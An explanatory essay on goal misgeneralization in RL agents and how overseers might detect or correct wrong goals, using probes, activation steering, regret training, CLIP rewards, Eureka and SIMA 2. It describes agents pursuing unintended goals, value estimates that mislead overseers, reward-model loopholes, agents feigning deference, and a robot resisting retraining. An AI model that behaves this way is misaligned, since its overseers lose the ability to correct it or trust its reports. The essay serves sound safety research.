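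Some wrong goals were harder to predict. In one maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It had trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

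### Working out the goal from behaviour

An agent that ends up in the wrong place may be pursuing the wrong goal or may just be lost. Langosco and colleagues distinguish these cases by comparing two explanations of a route τ:

P(τ | agent) = sum, over possible goals R, of P(τ | R) × P(R)

P(τ | device) = sum, over possible fixed rules d, of P(τ | d) × P(d)

An "agent" here pursues a goal, while a "device" only reacts to whatever is in front of it. If the system's behavior is more probable for an agent than for a device, and its reward is low, the system is competently pursuing something its designers didn't intend. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible goal.

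The researchers tried this on routes they had constructed in a small grid. Routes that led efficiently to the goal's old position were given a probability above 99.9% of being agent behaviour, even though the goal had moved. For routes with a lot of random wandering, that probability was only about 7%.

Listing the possible goals was easy for this grid because they were all the squares the agent could reach. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful list is hard to define in general and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. Like inverse reinforcement learning, the method can't find a goal that nobody put on the list.

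An agent's value function can mislead overseers about what the agent is pursuing, as it did in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues compared the function's estimates on 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. This suggested that the agent was trying to reach the wall there. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right in all 114 trials, even though its value estimate was highest just before the wall.

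The value function had learned to favour the wall and the policy had learned to go right, but neither had learned the intended goal. An overseer who read only the value function would have been wrong about where the agent was going.

### Looking for levels where the agent fails

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tried to prevent wrong goals without having to guess them. Their method looks for training levels where the agent does much worse than it could. The shortfall is called regret:

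regret(π, θ) = best possible value in level θ − value that policy π achieves there

Ordinary training maximises the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, while the agent learns to reduce it.

Suppose the dock is at the north end in 99% of simulated warehouses, and delivering the crates is worth 1 point. A robot that always goes north averages 0.99. If training can only get within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may well produce this robot, which would fail in every real warehouse with its dock elsewhere. An adversary would select the other 1% of warehouses, where the robot's regret is 1 point. If training got within 0.02 of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the robot couldn't ignore the dock's location.

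Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved both parts of this argument. Ordinary training can leave an agent with the wrong goal if the levels that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare enough. An agent that comes close to minimising worst-case regret does nearly as well as possible on any mix of levels the adversary could have chosen. The proof doesn't cover situations outside the adversary's set of levels.

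They then trained a mouse agent in three kinds of maze. With ordinary training, the mouse learned the wrong goal in two of them until about 10% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one, and in the third until about 1% did. In CoinRun, 2% was enough, which suggests that the amount of variety needed depends on the task. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels distinguished the goals. The strongest version worked in all three mazes even at 1 level in 100,000, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible score for each maze.

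No such program exists for a real warehouse, so the system would have to estimate regret, for example from the highest score the agent has ever achieved in a level. In the maze with keys and chests, this estimate was too low in the levels that mattered, because the agent rarely got a high score there by chance. As a result, one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training.

The method also assumes that the reward is right in the unusual levels. If the robot gets one point per crate, blocking the fire door causes no regret, so the adversary isn't rewarded for finding levels where that happens. But this is the only method here that doesn't require the overseers to know which wrong goal the robot might learn.

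### Choosing which moments to watch

An overseer has time to watch perhaps five minutes of a robot's week. HIGHLIGHTS, which Dan Amir and Ofra Amir introduced in 2018, picks those minutes using the agent's own estimates of future reward. It scores each situation s by how much the choice of action matters:

importance(s) = highest Q(s, a) − lowest Q(s, a)

Suppose the robot is at a junction where the best turn is worth 6 points and the worst is worth 5.9, because the robot can easily turn back. The importance of that moment is the difference, 0.1. At the edge of the dock with a full load, the best action is also worth 6 but the worst is worth nothing, so the importance is 6. The summary shows clips from around the moments with the highest importance, and an extended version also avoids clips that are too similar to each other.

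Amir and Amir tested the summaries with agents that played Ms. Pac-Man at different levels of skill. People who watched the summaries were better at judging which agent played well than people who watched clips chosen in simpler ways. In the same year, Sandy Huang and colleagues studied critical states, which are situations where, by the agent's estimate, taking a particular action is very important. Participants who saw what an agent did in these states could make better-informed decisions about whether to use it and when to take over from it. Tobias Huber and colleagues later added coloured overlays showing which parts of the screen had influenced the agent. Choosing important moments clearly helped people understand the agents, but the results for the overlays were mixed.

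These summaries need no words or human labels. They work well for judging competence but less well for discovering goals. If a robot loses nothing by blocking the fire door, the moment when it puts down the pallet would have an importance close to zero, so the summary would leave out the clip its overseers most need to see. CoinRun also suggests that the value estimates used to select the clips may not match what the policy pursues.

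A summary also can't include a situation that never arose. If the coin was always on the right, every clip would show a successful run. The overseers have to create that situation themselves, by moving the coin or building a warehouse with its dock at the south end. Summaries could still help them decide what to test. If the highlights all show the robot heading north, someone might wonder whether it is heading for the dock or just going north.

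### Finding human concepts in a chess program

Researchers can also look inside the network. As the agent acts, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small model that tries to predict some human concept from them. To look for "blocked exit" in the warehouse robot, someone would label thousands of camera images as blocked or clear, record the activations for each image, and fit a formula such as

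prediction = w · z + b

Here z is the list of activations, and w and b are numbers chosen to match the labels. If the probe also works on new images, the network contains information about blocked exits.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* used probes on a system that had learned chess entirely by playing itself, with no reward for playing like a human. The probes accurately predicted many human chess concepts from the system's activations. Many of the labels used to train the probes came from formulas that programmers had written into Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. The researchers also broke the activations down into recurring patterns without using labels, and people could make sense of several of those patterns.

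This is good news for overseers, since an agent without human data may still develop some concepts that people share. But chess concepts such as having more pieces help any player win, whereas the warehouse robot has no such reason to represent exits if blocking one never affects its reward.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the agent uses the information. The robot's network might register that an exit is blocked only because it registers the position of every object. To find out whether the information affects the robot's decisions, researchers have to change the activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

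### Teaching people what the program knows

Probes can only test for concepts that somebody has already thought of. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that chess players might not have.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" looked for patterns in AlphaZero's activations that distinguished the moves it preferred from those it rejected. The researchers kept a pattern only if another network could learn it from example positions and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these patterns, and after studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new positions.

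The teaching used examples, so nobody had to name a concept first, which is promising for agents that can't explain themselves. It still required a collection of human games for comparison and grandmasters with a lifetime of chess knowledge. With only four participants, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from practice. The experiment with the second network is stronger causal evidence that the examples taught something, because the researchers could measure how its play changed after it learned from them.

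*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of this work, concludes that AlphaZero may encode knowledge that humans don't yet have but could grasp. This conclusion is less general than it sounds because the researchers discarded patterns that the second network couldn't learn, so the grandmasters never saw the ones that were hardest to teach.

AlphaZero's concepts were also means of winning. Nobody needed to discover its goal, because its designers had programmed the rules of chess and a reward for winning. Overseers of a general agent would want to know which patterns in its network represent things it is trying to bring about, and which only help it do so.

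### Changing a plan from the inside

In a 2025 study, Thomas Bush and colleagues came closer to reading an agent's intentions. Their agent played Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one bad push can make a puzzle impossible to solve. The agent learned the game through reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game or a planning program.

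The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction. They did the same for where it would push the boxes. Together, the predictions mapped the agent's plan before it moved. The researchers could also make the agent follow a different route by changing the activations to represent that route, which showed that the plan inside the network influenced the agent's actions.

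The labels were easy to produce because a program could read them off the agent's later moves. People mainly contributed the guess that the network might represent future movements square by square. A similar map for the warehouse robot might show, while there was still time to switch on the lamp, that the robot was about to put a pallet in front of the fire door. It wouldn't show why, because a robot whose goal was to block the door could have the same plan as one that was only trying to take a shortcut.

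In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to find the goal itself inside an agent. They studied a maze agent from Langosco and colleagues' project, trained with cheese in or near the top right corner. Depending on the maze, it went to the cheese or to the corner. The researchers found 11 channels, or groups of activations, that tracked where the cheese was. By changing these activations, they could send the agent to some other parts of the maze without retraining it or moving the cheese.

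This is the most direct causal evidence that a goal inside a language-free agent can be found and changed. The control was only partial, since the network stored information about its goals in several places. The researchers also knew what to look for, because they could see the cheese on the screen and the earlier experiments had identified the corner as the other likely goal.

### A goal that people have no concept for

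Suppose the warehouse robot has learned to seek a combination of shelf spacing, floor vibration and reflected light that occurred wherever deliveries went well in training. No person has noticed this combination or had a reason to name it.

A probe would be of little use, because nobody could label the examples. But the combination usually occurs near the dock, so a probe for "close to the dock" would work well and might falsely reassure the overseers that the robot cares about the dock. Changing the activations that this probe identifies might also redirect the robot, if they overlap with the ones that matter. The overseers would discover the mistake only in a building where the combination and the dock were far apart.

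Methods that look for patterns without labels could find the combination, but only as one unnamed pattern among thousands. The overseers could collect the situations where it is strongest, much as Schut and colleagues collected chess positions, and try to learn it from these examples. They could then test their understanding by predicting where the robot would go in an unfamiliar building. The chess players could check their answers against the moves of a program they knew was better than they were. Overseers have no such authority on what the robot should pursue, so they would have to rely on its behaviour and observe it in enough different buildings to rule out other explanations.

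Overseers might be able to predict the robot's behavior without understanding it. If weakening one pattern stops the robot from repeatedly visiting an empty corner, they have learned that the pattern matters and that "deliver crates to the dock" doesn't fully describe its goal. That would be enough to justify keeping the robot out of service. Deciding whether the unnamed goal would be harmful somewhere else is much harder. Some researchers have trained models to put this kind of evidence into words, but overseers would still need to determine whether the words are right.

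Minimax regret training does not need a concept, because its adversary only has to find a warehouse where the robot delivers too few crates. It could catch this robot as soon as the simulator produced a building with the combination and the dock in different places. But it would miss a goal that never reduces deliveries, whatever else that goal led the robot to do.

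## Would attaching a language model solve the problem?

The warehouse robot and its overseers can't talk to each other, so an obvious remedy is to attach a language model. The model could turn the overseers' sentences into goals or rewards for the robot. It could also watch the robot and describe its behaviour to them. Alternatively, the overseers could build the robot on a language model from the start.

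### Scoring pictures against a sentence

A vision-language model is a network trained on pictures and text together. One widely used example, CLIP, learned from pictures with captions. It turns a picture into one list of numbers and a sentence into another, and its training made the two lists similar when the caption belonged to the picture. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this similarity as a reward:

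reward = (s · i) / (|s| × |i|)

Here s is the list for the sentence and i is the list for the current image. The reward is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, with lists of two numbers, a sentence at (1, 0) gives a reward of 0.6 to an image at (0.6, 0.8) and 0.8 to an image at (0.8, 0.6). The agent receives only the reward, never the sentence, so it needs no language of its own.

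The researchers tried eight sentences, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", on a simulated human-like body. For each sentence they ran the training four times, kept the version with the highest CLIP reward, and had a person watch 100 recordings of it. A recording counted as a success if the body held the pose at least half the time. The success rate was 100% for kneeling, standing up, raising the arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position, 64% for hands on hips, and 0% for standing on one leg and crossing the arms.

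The body learned to kneel, raise its arms, do the splits and sit in the lotus position only when trained with the largest publicly available version of CLIP, a vision-language model. In a simple task of driving a car up a hill, training failed until the researchers gave the hill and the car realistic textures. *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* (2023) describes using an unmodified CLIP model to train a single agent on thousands of goals stated in language.

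Rocamonde and colleagues also partly solved the problem that a goal photograph doesn't show which details matter. They gave CLIP a second sentence describing the ordinary situation, "a humanoid robot", and reduced the influence of anything in the image unrelated to the difference between the two sentences. Removing this influence entirely usually worked less well than removing some of it, since the difference between two short sentences may not capture everything relevant.

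For the fire door, this is an improvement on the wordless channels. CLIP has learned roughly what people call a fire exit, so the prompt "a fire exit with nothing in front of it" might still work in a building where the door is green. But each score depends on a single image, so the method has the same limits as a goal photograph. CLIP is also poor at spatial reasoning, which it would need to judge whether pallets two metres away block the way out.

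A high score also doesn't guarantee success. In the two tasks with a success rate of zero, the researchers had chosen the agent that CLIP scored highest, and it never did what the sentence described. Rocamonde and colleagues attribute the failures to known limitations of current models, and describe the method as remarkably robust when the model is large enough. Holding a pose is a mild test of that robustness, because a simulated body has few ways to score well without doing the task, and a general agent would have many more. If the goal were a clear exit, for example, the agent might discover that a close-up of the exit sign scores highest. CLIP also stays fixed during training, and the Atari agents trained on fixed reward models found loopholes in them.

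### Asking a language model to write the reward

A language model can also write the reward function as code. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were less than ideal. Its system uses GPT-4 to automate this trial and error.

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task in English and the program code for the environment, without any existing reward. It writes 16 reward functions.
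2. The system trains an agent on each one and measures how well the agent does the task, using a success score that people supplied.
3. GPT-4 receives the best reward function and a written summary of how each of its parts changed during training. It then writes 16 more.

The system repeats this for five rounds and runs the whole search five times, so it can try 400 reward functions for one task. Across 29 simulated robotics tasks, its rewards beat those written by experts on 83%. One of its rewards, combined with a planned series of lessons, taught a simulated hand to spin a pen. The search selected rewards using the same score that later decided the winner, which favours Eureka, but the training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards.

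Overseers can still go wrong when they choose the success score. Suppose they ask for a reward for warehouse deliveries and use the number of crates delivered as the score. GPT-4 was trained on text about fire doors and might add a penalty for blocking one, even if the overseers didn't ask for it. But if robots deliver more crates when they block the door, the search will discard that reward and keep one without the penalty. To prevent this, the overseers have to include the door in the score themselves, so they have to notice the omission they hoped the language model would catch. They also need a way to detect a blocked door.

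Eureka is more promising as a way to correct an agent. Ma and colleagues report that people can describe in ordinary text what they dislike about a robot's behaviour, and GPT-4 revises the reward to fit. An overseer could write that the robot should keep every exit clear, including exits it hasn't seen yet, and explain why. The revised reward could contain a rule that covers all of them, whereas a single reward of minus one gives the robot information about only one crate on one occasion. The robot still has to be retrained on the new reward, and the method doesn't make it willing to be retrained.

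### Putting the agent's behaviour into words

Communication in the other direction needs a model that turns behaviour into sentences. The overseers could record people explaining what they are doing as they drive the robot, then train a language model to produce similar explanations from the camera image and the robot's movement. If the robot took a longer route, the model might output, "I'm going this way to keep the exit clear."

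That would be a sensible reason for a person to take the detour, but it may not be the robot's. The robot might have taken the longer route because of the spacing of the shelves. The model receives only the scene and the movement, so its explanation, like a preview, can't distinguish robots that move alike for different reasons. The explanation adds the reason people usually have for such a movement, but overseers can't assume that an agent that didn't learn from people has the same reason.

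Even people's explanations of their own actions are imperfect training data. For some of the recordings used to train *SIMA 2*, players described their actions afterwards, and the researchers note that these descriptions weren't causally tied to what the players had intended. The researchers therefore also recorded pairs of people, with one giving an instruction before the other acted on it. This makes the reason for an action much clearer, but the method can't record the reasons of a robot that sets its own subtasks.

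The model could also receive the robot's internal activations, so that two robots with different goals might get different explanations. But training it this way requires the right explanation for each set of activations, and the overseers wanted the model because they don't know those explanations. They can still test the explanations it gives. If the model attributes the detour to the exit, they can move the exit and see whether the robot changes its route.

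Descriptions of what happened are easier to trust than explanations of why, because an overseer can check a claim such as "A pallet stood in front of the east door from 10.15 to 10.40" against the recording.

### Agents built on a language model

SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's agent for 3D games, starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Gemini. The agent sees the screen, controls the keyboard and mouse, and can write to the user or to itself. The researchers trained it mostly on recordings of people playing, mixed with some of Gemini's original training data to preserve its general abilities. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check the result.

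Reading alone had not taught Gemini to act. Without training on play, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the tasks in the ten training environments and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. SIMA 2 roughly doubled SIMA 1's success rate and came close to that of experienced players. In Minecraft, which was not part of its training on play, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 did so in two. The training on play also lowered the model's scores by about 15% on a mathematics test and about 20% on a science test, which the researchers consider a modest loss.

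Overseers can easily tell this agent much of what they would want to tell an agent without language. A user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", and it worked out in writing that this meant the red house. It asks for clarification if a request is ambiguous, and it follows instructions in French or Mandarin although all its gameplay training was in English. A user can also draw on the screen to show it a place or an object.

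Players' recordings don't contain their thoughts, so the researchers had Gemini Pro add reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good examples, consistent with what the player could see and did. The added reasons are plausible, but another model wrote them after the event. SIMA 2 learned from these examples to write its reasoning before it acts. That text then becomes part of its input, so it can affect what the agent does, and the tomato example suggests that it sometimes does. Success at games doesn't show how often SIMA 2's actions depend on its stated reasons.

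SIMA 2 can also learn a new game without further human demonstrations:

1. One Gemini model looks at the game and sets a task that SIMA 2 can probably do.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, based on written criteria. These include completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of 50 counts as success.
4. SIMA 2 trains on its scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

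The researchers tested this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 hadn't trained on. With a fixed list of tasks in place of the first step, the agent went from succeeding at less than a quarter of the tasks to succeeding at all of them, and its average score ended above that of experienced players. These scores came from the same Gemini model whose scores the agent was learning to raise, so some of the gain could reflect that model's scoring habits rather than better play. The full cycle provided better evidence. When people instructed the resulting agent, it got much further in the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

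People's judgement enters this cycle mainly through the criteria, which the researchers adjusted until the scores agreed with people's choices between a small number of recordings. In a warehouse, a robot that detoured to keep the fire door clear might lose points for an unnecessary action if Gemini didn't recognise the purpose of the detour. The overseers could then add a sentence to the criteria. That is much less work than teaching the idea of an exit through examples, but somebody still has to notice the problem, and the scores are based only on what is in the video.

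ByteDance's *Lumine* (2025) shows that an agent like this needs little language training once it is built on a language model. ByteDance started from Qwen2-VL, an openly available vision-language model, and trained it on 1,731 hours of people playing the game Genshin Impact, 200 hours of play with instructions, and only 15 hours with written reasoning. Lumine finished a five-hour storyline about as efficiently as a person. Without further training, it also completed the five-hour first chapter of another game, Honkai: Star Rail.

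Lumine writes out its reasoning only when it needs to, which saves time but leaves overseers with no text for most of its actions. The text it does write may still be fairly informative, because it serves as Lumine's long-term memory. Lumine sees five images a second and keeps at most its 20 latest steps in context, or about four seconds of play, so a plan that lasts an hour has to be recorded in text that people can read.

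Both agents learned their language from human text and most of their skill from human players, so neither shows that overseers could talk to the kind of system David Silver wants to build. An agent that had discovered its own strategies would have learned from neither source, and developers who wanted to talk to it would have to attach a language model afterwards.

### Choosing a goal from what the agent already knows

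Some researchers propose to make more direct use of what an agent has learned. Overseers would let it learn about the world by any method, find a concept inside its network that they want it to care about, and make that concept its goal. Steven Byrnes described one version in 2023, in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI*. Seth Herd groups it with similar proposals in *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*. In his summary, the overseers get the agent to think about the concept, then change the connections from the active part of the network to its value function.

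In a simplified picture, the value of a plan is the sum of the values of the concepts it involves. If "crate at the dock" is worth 1 point and the overseers set "blocked exit" to −100, a plan that delivers three crates and blocks an exit is worth −97. The overseers only have to find where the agent's network represents a blocked exit, rather than teach the agent what one is by rewarding examples.

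Picking out a concept inside an agent is much easier if the agent knows language. Byrnes assumes an agent that has encountered a lot of human language and so has a concept such as "human flourishing", which overseers can activate by using the words. To pick out the concept of a blocked exit in a robot without language, they would need to train a probe. A vision-language model could label the thousands of images this requires, but the robot may have no concept of a blocked exit for the probe to detect.

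The overseers could also find the wrong pattern. A pattern that becomes active when someone in a video says "human flourishing" might represent a person saying those words, and a pattern that responds to exits might represent green signs. Patterns for abstract goals such as "defer to the overseers" are even harder to identify, because the overseers would need to observe the agent sincerely deferring, and an agent that was pretending would look the same from outside.

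Byrnes worries more about what happens after the edit, and he describes a dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. If the value function keeps learning from reward, it will gradually come to match the reward, including any loopholes. If the overseers stop it from learning, or protect the new goal from change, the agent keeps a fixed goal while its understanding of the world changes. Suppose the warehouse replaces its fire door with an escape chute. The robot's old concept of an exit might or might not cover the chute, and the overseers could not control which. Such changes are certain to happen to an agent that never stops learning, like the one Richard Sutton plans.

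A commenter on the original plan argued that people often protect a shallow version of what they claim to value, for instance by avoiding every argument in the name of harmony, and judge any proposed correction by that version. A robot that valued exits that look clear on camera would likewise have little reason to accept a more demanding idea of "clear". The overseers would then have to get the edit right the first time, or have some way to repeat it even if the robot resisted.

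Byrnes has become more pessimistic about his own plan. In *My AGI safety research*, a review of his work in 2025, he writes that the plan has "severe issues" that might not be solvable, but that he has no better ideas. Herd's more hopeful argument is strongest for agents that understand human language well, and the overseers of those agents also have the most alternatives.

### What reaches the robot

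Suppose an overseer wants the floor by the fire door kept clear this afternoon because an inspector is due. If a language model writes the robot's rewards, she can tell it this in a sentence, and it can produce a reward that penalises crates by the door until the inspector leaves. She can again state an intention or explain a correction, but the robot still receives only numbers and can't ask her what to do if the inspector is late.

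With a model that describes the robot's behaviour, she can find out whether it has left crates there before, and when. She can check that report, but the robot's reasons remain as uncertain as before. If she has both models, she can explain about the inspector and get a sensible reply about the robot's plans for the afternoon. But language models produce both halves of that conversation, and the robot may be pursuing something that appears in neither.

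An agent like SIMA 2 can receive her explanation directly, ask when the inspector is leaving, and say what it intends to do. This is the only one of these arrangements in which the system that understands the words also moves the crates. She still has to look at the floor by the door to see whether it did what it said.
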